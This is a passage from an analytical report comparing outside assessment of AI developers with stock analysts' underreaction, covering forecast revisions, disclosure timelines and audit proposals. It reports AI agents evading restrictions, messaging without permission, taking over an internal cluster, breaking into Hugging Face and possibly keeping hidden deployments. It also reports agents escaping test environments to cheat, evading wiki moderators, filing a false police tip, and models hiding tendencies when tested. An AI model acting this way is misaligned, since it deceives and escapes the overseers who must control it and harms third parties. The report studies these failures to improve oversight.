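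The gap after 13 July drew the sharpest criticism. The writer Dwarkesh Patel argued that the public evidence did not rule out that agents had set up lasting hidden deployments inside OpenAI, although he doubted that they had. Platformer called OpenAI's discussion of that period minimal. OpenAI's report describes agents gaining full control of a research cluster on 19 July and the shutdowns that followed, but the independent team examined neither.

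### Other developers and officials

OpenAI was not the only developer with such incidents. Anthropic had reported agents escaping from test environments to cheat on tasks. Kahn (2026) reported in a Fortune newsletter on 1 September that Anthropic had temporarily paused some training. Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, wrote that the right response was to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to his own company. Platformer quoted him and cited a study by the UK's AISI, which found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time.

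A later case suggests that OpenAI's new monitoring may also have gaps. The Next Web reported that AI agents edited a German wiki, shared ways around its restrictions and set up backup pages when moderators removed their work. About half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from the cloud service that OpenAI uses. This evidence is suggestive at best, because anyone can choose such a name or rent space on that service. If the agents did belong to OpenAI, its monitoring missed them even though the evidence was in public server logs.

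US Senator Maria Cantwell raised the attack at a hearing the week after OpenAI's first statement, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the logs and called for a full congressional investigation in a letter published by his office. OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing to its reports, its conference talk and the independent investigation. In a second letter, also published by his office, Casar called the reply "insufficient" because OpenAI had still not released the logs.

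Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September. He called OpenAI's failure to act more drastically "reckless" and complained that the company had "redacted many important details". According to TechSpot, he sent Sam Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October. Senator Richard Blumenthal separately asked about earlier containment failures and the restrictions on the independent investigators.

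The legislators' demands show how little disclosure the public could require. OpenAI chose to publish its report and let investigators in, and no American law required that much detail. The EU's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach may not have applied either, because most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

### What was hidden, and from whom

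| Fact | When someone at OpenAI knew | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| Agents were exchanging messages without permission | About 26 May | 5 August |
| Agents had taken control of an internal system | 5 July | By 10 August |
| OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the attack |
| About 700 agents took part, most of them not seeking answers | During the investigations of July and August | 26 August |

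The first fact is the closest counterpart to a bank's hidden loss. Some of OpenAI's staff knew for about ten weeks that agents were evading their restrictions, but outsiders did not. An evaluator allowed to interview those staff in June might have found out, and the public might have too if the law had required OpenAI to publish reports of such incidents.

Even OpenAI did not know about the breach itself on 14 July, so no evaluator could have learned of it from a manager. The evidence was in OpenAI's logs, much as the euro area banks' unrecorded losses were in their loan files. Someone would have had to read the logs to find it, so a rule requiring developers to report what they know would not have helped.

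Before the attack, outsiders could see that OpenAI's models cheated and hid their misbehaviour. METR reported both in June but treated them as signs that OpenAI's monitoring worked. This is the strongest evidence in the case that an outside assessor discounted a warning, but it is weaker than it looks because METR was judging the risk of a catastrophe, which did not happen, and had already said that small rogue deployments were plausible.

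Published judgments then changed quickly. Two months after METR's reassurance, Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She meant how far the agents' behaviour had come, not a 50% probability. She also expected that agents could maintain a hidden deployment inside a developer within six months. METR had already expected sturdier deployments within months, so her forecast of what agents could do changed less than her view of what they might try to do.

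Public estimates of the incident's size kept rising, from one or two agents to about 700, which is consistent with underreaction. But most revisions followed facts that OpenAI or the investigators had just released, so outsiders may have responded correctly to each one. They could still have expected the first account to be incomplete, since OpenAI had learned of its own role only the day before and Merrill Lynch's first subprime figures had also been far too low.

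One incident can't show whether outsiders usually make this mistake. This one got two long reports because it was serious, and incidents that turn out to be smaller than they first seemed rarely get that much study. A fair test would need first impressions and final findings for a large set of incidents, chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. METR's list of 44 incidents includes the severity of each, but not outsiders' first impressions.

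## What does analyst research predict for AI developers, and where does the comparison fail?

If AI assessors behave like stock analysts, the Hugging Face attack should be one example of patterns that recur across many developers, forecasts and incidents. Research on analysts suggests five such patterns, and future evidence could disprove any of them.

| Prediction | What would prove it wrong | Evidence from AI so far |
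|---|---|---|
| 1. After bad news, assessors revise repeatedly in the same direction | A revision is as likely to reverse the last one as to continue it | Mixed |
| 2. Assessors revise more slowly about developers that disclose less | Early revisions predict later ones equally well for open and secretive developers | Untested |
| 3. People who gain from finding problems move before people who depend on the developer | Dependent assessors give the first public warning at least as often | Thin and mixed |
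| 4. Long prose about risk improves judgement less than comparable figures that someone has checked | Forecasts improve as much after prose as after figures | One case in favour |
| 5. One forced disclosure leads to others | Developers reveal no more problems in the months afterwards than in the months before | Some support from 2026 |

### Do AI forecasters keep revising in the same direction?

Testing the first prediction requires a series of dated forecasts by the same person. Evaluators such as METR rarely publish such forecasts, but several groups forecast when AI will reach certain abilities. An earlier forecast date is bad news for anyone worried about risk because it leaves less time to prepare.

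The longest series comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have recorded their median dates for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the chance is 50%.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
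|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both men moved their forecasts earlier for years, later during 2025, and earlier again throughout 2026. Lifland attributed his 2025 changes partly to corrections in the group's forecasting model and partly to evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new version released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old version had. Other forecasters were also moving later. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered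 its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by 2028 because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress.

The reversal came in April 2026, with AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It focused on the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. New models had continued a fast trend in METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates again, to November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland.

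We can apply the revision test to these dates by dividing each forecaster's second revision by the first. Kokotajlo's revisions were about 18 months and then about seven, a ratio of 0.4. Lifland's ratio was about 0.3. If no news had arrived between April and August, these ratios would estimate L, the weight a forecaster leaves on the old forecast, and we would expect a third revision of only two or three months.

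The third revision was much larger. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

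The group now forecasts a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. By 10 November, every member thought it would probably happen in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

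### Why a run of revisions can be honest

Someone who reacts perfectly to each piece of news will still sometimes revise several times in the same direction. If each revision is equally likely to go either way, three in a row will all go the same way a quarter of the time. Lifland, who has a longer record, revised his date ten times between 2021 and November 2026 and changed direction only twice in nine opportunities. By chance, he would change direction that rarely about 9% of the time. That is weak evidence of underreaction, and weaker still because forecasters tend to publish when they have something to change.

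Many forecasters moved together in November, but this also adds little evidence, because they were all reacting to the same METR report and their revisions are close to a single observation.

A forecaster's median date can also move later without any mistake on her part. Suppose she thinks an event has the same chance of happening each year until it happens, and a 50% chance of happening within ten years. In 2025 her median is 2035. If the event has not happened by 2026, her median is 2036, and it moves a year later for each further year without the event. This can't explain all of Kokotajlo's change in 2025, since his date moved by more than three years in twelve months, but it may explain some of it. Researchers would do better to ask for the probability that an event will happen by a fixed date, and to keep the question open until that date whether or not the event happens.

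The best way to distinguish underreaction from a response to real news is to check whether the information was already available. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of November's revisions corrected an earlier failure to revise, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their own pace and a METR report from inside Anthropic was bound to show something similar.

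The August forecast lets us check this. One of its methods starts from the coding speed-up, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. It assumes that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles at regular intervals until the speed-up reaches 20, the level Kokotajlo associated with the Automated Coder:

months to go = doubling time × log₂(19 / current gain)

Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, a gain of 1, and the doubling time at five months, which gives about 21 months, or May 2028. But Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 4 in an April survey, and their answers over time, adjusted for one unusually strong model, implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Those numbers give about nine months from April, or the start of 2027. The forecast therefore shifts by more than a year depending on how far one trusts Anthropic's employees.

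Kokotajlo had good reasons for discounting them. People tend to exaggerate how much a new tool helps them, and METR's study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was an underestimate. An outsider should revise an estimate only partway in response to noisy evidence, then finish revising it, up or down, once somebody has checked that evidence. METR's check happened to support the faster estimate. We'd need many such cases to know whether forecasters discount companies' statements too heavily.

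### What larger groups of forecasters did

The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). One revision can't show underreaction, so the test will be whether Sentinel's next revision goes the same way.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) offers a more systematic comparison. It asked the same 264 people the same question twice, nine months apart. Some were AI experts and others were superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rank 7 and the rise of humans ranks 10. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose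 by more than that, and 11% fell by more.

These are small changes for nine months of rapid progress, but nobody can say how large they should have been, and the result won't be known until 2040. Another question from the same survey is easier to judge. The panel forecast the longest software task, measured in hours of human work, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The AI Futures Project estimated that the record had recently been doubling every four to four and a half months, which would have given about 5.5 to 6.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

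Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same error across 18 months of forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% in September. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open mathematics problem until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

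Todd's explanation of his own mistakes closely matches the definition of underreaction. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was defensible at the time, and it becomes a bias only if forecasters keep doing it after each acceleration.

His scoring also slightly favours his conclusion. In October 2026, a forecast for December was clearly too low if AI had already passed it, but a forecast that seemed too high could still come true. This hardly matters with a gap as wide as 32% versus 94%, but it could in closer cases.

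Other scorecards found the opposite error, with progress slower than forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised the estimate to 75%, and in August gave a range of 70% to 90%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that some forecasts of 2025 benchmark results had also been too high. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that their forecasts came close if readers took "six months" to mean six to 18 months.

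These forecasts only partly fit the first prediction. Most forecasters revised their forecasts too little in 2025 and early 2026, then revised them again in the same direction. But Kokotajlo's current view is closer to the one he held at the start of 2025 than to the one he held a year later, so over the longer period he seems to have overreacted to a slow year. Stock analysts similarly underreact when forecasting next year's earnings and overreact when forecasting long-run growth. The AI evidence comes from a few people who share information and influence one another, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

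### The other four predictions

The forecasts above can't be used to test the second prediction, because they concern AI as a whole or the best model from any company. A test would need repeated forecasts about each developer, such as the chance that it will report a serious incident by a given date. Researchers could then compare the slope of forecast errors on forecast revisions for open and secretive developers.

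Even that test could miss the problem. A developer that discloses almost nothing gives assessors little reason to revise their forecasts, so the forecasts may look stable only because assessors have learned nothing new. November's large revisions followed a report on Anthropic, which gives evaluators access. If a competitor had sped up just as much without giving anyone access, nobody would have changed their forecast. A better test would measure how long outsiders take to learn what the developer's staff already know, as Vyas did for banks by comparing their write-downs with market prices.

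The July 2026 attack gives mixed evidence on the third prediction. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, which fits. But METR, which needs developers' permission to see inside them, had warned in May that small unauthorised deployments of agents were plausible, before anyone with an obvious interest in embarrassing OpenAI did. Stock analysts who recommended Anthropic's shares had little reason to look for safety problems, so we can learn little from their silence about who would move first.

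Outsiders can also go wrong by discounting what interested parties say. The heads of AI companies predicted the pace of progress more accurately than superforecasters did, although they gain from optimism about AI and sceptics had good reason to doubt them. Outsiders do better to measure how much a source has exaggerated in the past than to ignore it.

The best example of the fourth prediction is how forecasters treated two statements about Anthropic's research. In August, the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled its pace, so the speed-up could be 1.3 times or 1.9 times. METR's November estimate gave a range and a rough share for AI's contribution. The AI Futures Project could put those numbers into its model, and said that METR's report was the biggest reason for its revision. By contrast, Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors appear to have changed few analysts' ratings.

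The figures and the independent checking arrived together in that case, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Most of METR's best evidence is also redacted, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so forecasters were trusting METR's judgement more than they were checking a figure. A statement can change forecasts without improving them, and we'll only know whether these improved when they come due.

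Events after the attack support the fifth prediction. OpenAI's first admission led to a conference talk, a long report and an outside investigation, each of which revealed something new. In October Anthropic published its own account of unintended actions by its models. Claude had given Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted 20 visa forms on a government website, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Anthropic said it was disconnecting its internal tests from the live internet.

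Developers may have disclosed more because the attack made silence look suspicious, as the theory of unraveling predicts. Or they may have had more to disclose, since agents were becoming more capable and staff were looking harder for misbehaviour. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know when staff discovered each incident as well as when the public heard about it.

### Where the comparison fails

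Unlike stock analysts, AI assessors don't get a result every quarter to compare with their forecasts. Asking them to forecast things that do get measured, such as revenue, test scores or the length of the tasks AI completes, can partly fix this. Their answers show whether they are too slow to revise their views in general, but not whether they are too slow when the evidence is about danger.

There are also very few developers. Bouchaud and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.165 from about 54,000 company-years of data. If errors and revisions vary by about the same amount, researchers would need roughly 290 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a slope that small. With one forecast per quarter for each of five developers, that would take more than 14 years. Asking ten questions about each developer would shorten the wait, but by less than a factor of ten, because the answers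 would be related. A larger bias would take fewer forecasts to detect.

The problem is worse for catastrophes. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2030 if progress is rapid, and 0.08% if it is slow. If the true chance under rapid progress is 5%, there will still be no such catastrophe 95% of the time, and the experts' estimate will look fine. An accurate forecaster and a complacent one will both lower their estimates a little after each year without a catastrophe.

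People often respond by forecasting smaller disasters. On the same panel, experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters a 70% chance, that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion. The experts thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which implies roughly a 15% chance of one by then. Waiting for smaller disasters would still be slow, and they may have different causes from large ones.

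A question's wording can also affect how a forecast is scored. Panel members gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released the models.

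AI forecasts also depend on a condition that earnings forecasts rarely have. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If its warnings persuade companies or governments to pause, nobody will be able to score the forecast fairly, and people may wrongly remember it as a false alarm.

Short sellers were the first outsiders to act before the banking crisis, but nobody can make quite the same bet on AI risk. Investors can now bet against Anthropic's shares, but the share price depends mostly on revenue, and a more dangerous model may also be more profitable. After a real catastrophe, the winnings might be worthless. Insurers are a possible substitute, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry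 insurance that explicitly covers them. But insurers would have less reason to study the largest risks if Anthropic is right that the whole industry could not pay for an AI catastrophe.

A bank's managers could have found out which loans they held, but AI developers may not know what their models will do. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week later. The theory of unraveling assumes that companies know what they are hiding, so a silent developer may deserve less suspicion than a silent bank, though just as much concern. Evaluators do have the advantage of being able to run the model.

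That advantage shrinks if models can recognise a test and hide tendencies they would show elsewhere, since a bad loan does not improve when an inspector reads its file. Records of what agents did during real work, which Charnock and colleagues include among the documents evaluators should see, partly avoid this problem. Unannounced assessments, which their paper lists as an option, might also help. Neither helps with a model that behaves as though someone is watching until it sees a chance to do real damage.

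The last difference is that outside assessors of AI developers may overreact, contrary to the hypothesis that they underreact. Mowshowitz thinks most of November's revisions went in the right direction, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome and not just a possibility. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year somewhat below 50%. The revision test can detect either error. If the AI Futures Project overreacted in November, its next few updates should on average move its forecast dates later, and if it underreacted, they should move them earlier still.

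### Which disclosure rules does the evidence favour?

A measure below is "supported" if studies with a comparison group found that something similar made analysts more accurate. It is "plausible" if the finance evidence is indirect or an AI case points the same way, and "speculative" if the argument for it rests mainly on reasoning. No study has tested even the supported measures on AI developers' disclosures.

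| Measure | Grade | Main evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines for reporting | Supported | Forecasts improved more where unlisted companies published their accounts early | Early reports will contain mistakes |
| Enforcement with serious penalties | Supported | International accounting standards helped only where regulators enforced accounting rules strictly | Regulators need expert staff, and lawyers may make companies more guarded |
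| Reports on models used only inside the company | Plausible | Rules helped most when they revealed something new | Competitors and thieves learn what the developer has |
| Incident counts in a fixed format | Plausible | Division results and loan detail helped analysts | Counts can punish developers that look hardest |
| Correction of earlier claims | Plausible | Restated accounts exposed what American companies had been hiding | Developers may claim less in the first place |
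| Regular audits by outsiders | Plausible | European supervisors found hidden losses that outsiders could not | Expensive, and auditors may depend on their clients |
| Dated numerical judgements from assessors | Speculative | Researchers can measure analysts' errors only because forecasts have numbers and dates | False precision, and pressure to copy other assessors |

Deadlines matter because information quickly becomes less useful. Some of OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' messages for ten weeks before the public did. Under a five-day deadline like the EU Code's, outsiders might have learned of them in early June, although the rule would have to cover unauthorised behaviour as well as completed harm. The first report would have been incomplete, as OpenAI's was in July, so developers should also have to correct their reports. The same duty should cover reassuring statements. If a developer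 has said that its safeguards are robust and later learns otherwise, it should correct the document where it said so.

Charnock and colleagues propose something similar for assessments. A developer would publish a response listing which of the evaluators' recommendations it intends to adopt, and then report on its progress. This takes little effort and gives outsiders a dated promise they can check.

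Incident counts from AI developers need more care than those from banks. Suppose developer A monitors 90% of its agents' work and finds 18 incidents, while developer B monitors 10% and finds 4. If incidents are equally common in unmonitored work, A has about 20 and B has about 40, despite B's lower published count. A useful format would include the share of work monitored, the amount of agent activity, and how the developer found each incident. Developers would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Ziosi and colleagues describe a field without a stable scientific consensus, so a format fixed too early might measure the wrong things. SFAS 131 made analysts more accurate without a standard definition of profit, which suggests that regulators could begin with each developer's own categories, as long as the developer keeps them the same across reports.

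Reports on internal models would reveal the most, because the public has almost no other source of information about them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model, and Anthropic's August risk report shows that publication is possible. But describing a model's capabilities also helps competitors see what they have to match. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing safety findings immediately and capability details later.

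The published proposals are most ambitious about enforcement. Illinois has gone further than California by requiring large developers to have an outsider audit their compliance with its law, SB 315, every year. An annual audit would suit a company whose accounts change slowly, but Brundage and colleagues argue that findings about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They say audits should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. New releases and serious incidents would prompt extra reviews.

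They also define four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor had to take on trust. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, the recommended next goal for the leading developers, auditors use more private information and examine the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. The terms of METR's reports differ, so labels like these would help readers judge how much to rely on each one.

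The financial record is a reason for caution about audits. Auditors gave no formal warning about the survival of any bank in Desai and colleagues' sample in 2006 or 2007, and the European reviewers who did find hidden losses worked for a banking supervisor. Brundage and colleagues want safeguards against companies shopping for friendly auditors, waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed American companies. Such a body would cost money and could be slow, but without one nobody would routinely check the auditors' work.

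Dated numerical judgements are the cheapest item on the list and have the least direct evidence, because researchers have not compared assessors who give numbers with similar assessors who don't. An evaluator could add one line to a report, such as "a 20% chance that this developer will disclose an unauthorised deployment of agents by 30 June 2027". A standard way to score it is:

score = (probability − outcome)²

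The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. An evaluator who gives a 20% chance that the deployment will come to light scores 0.64 if it does and 0.04 if it doesn't. One score means little, but after fifty, readers could see whether evaluators with private access score better than those without, and whether evaluators' estimates rise gradually after each incident.

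Evaluators would have to forecast whether an event will be disclosed, since nobody can score a forecast about an event that stays hidden. A secretive developer would therefore make a pessimistic evaluator look wrong. Evaluators might also adjust their probabilities to avoid annoying a developer, as Ke and Yu suspected analysts of doing with their forecasts. Publishing the probabilities would at least let readers look for this bias. Developers could help by leaving such judgements unredacted, as Anthropic did with METR's conclusions in November, since a probability reveals very little about how a model works.
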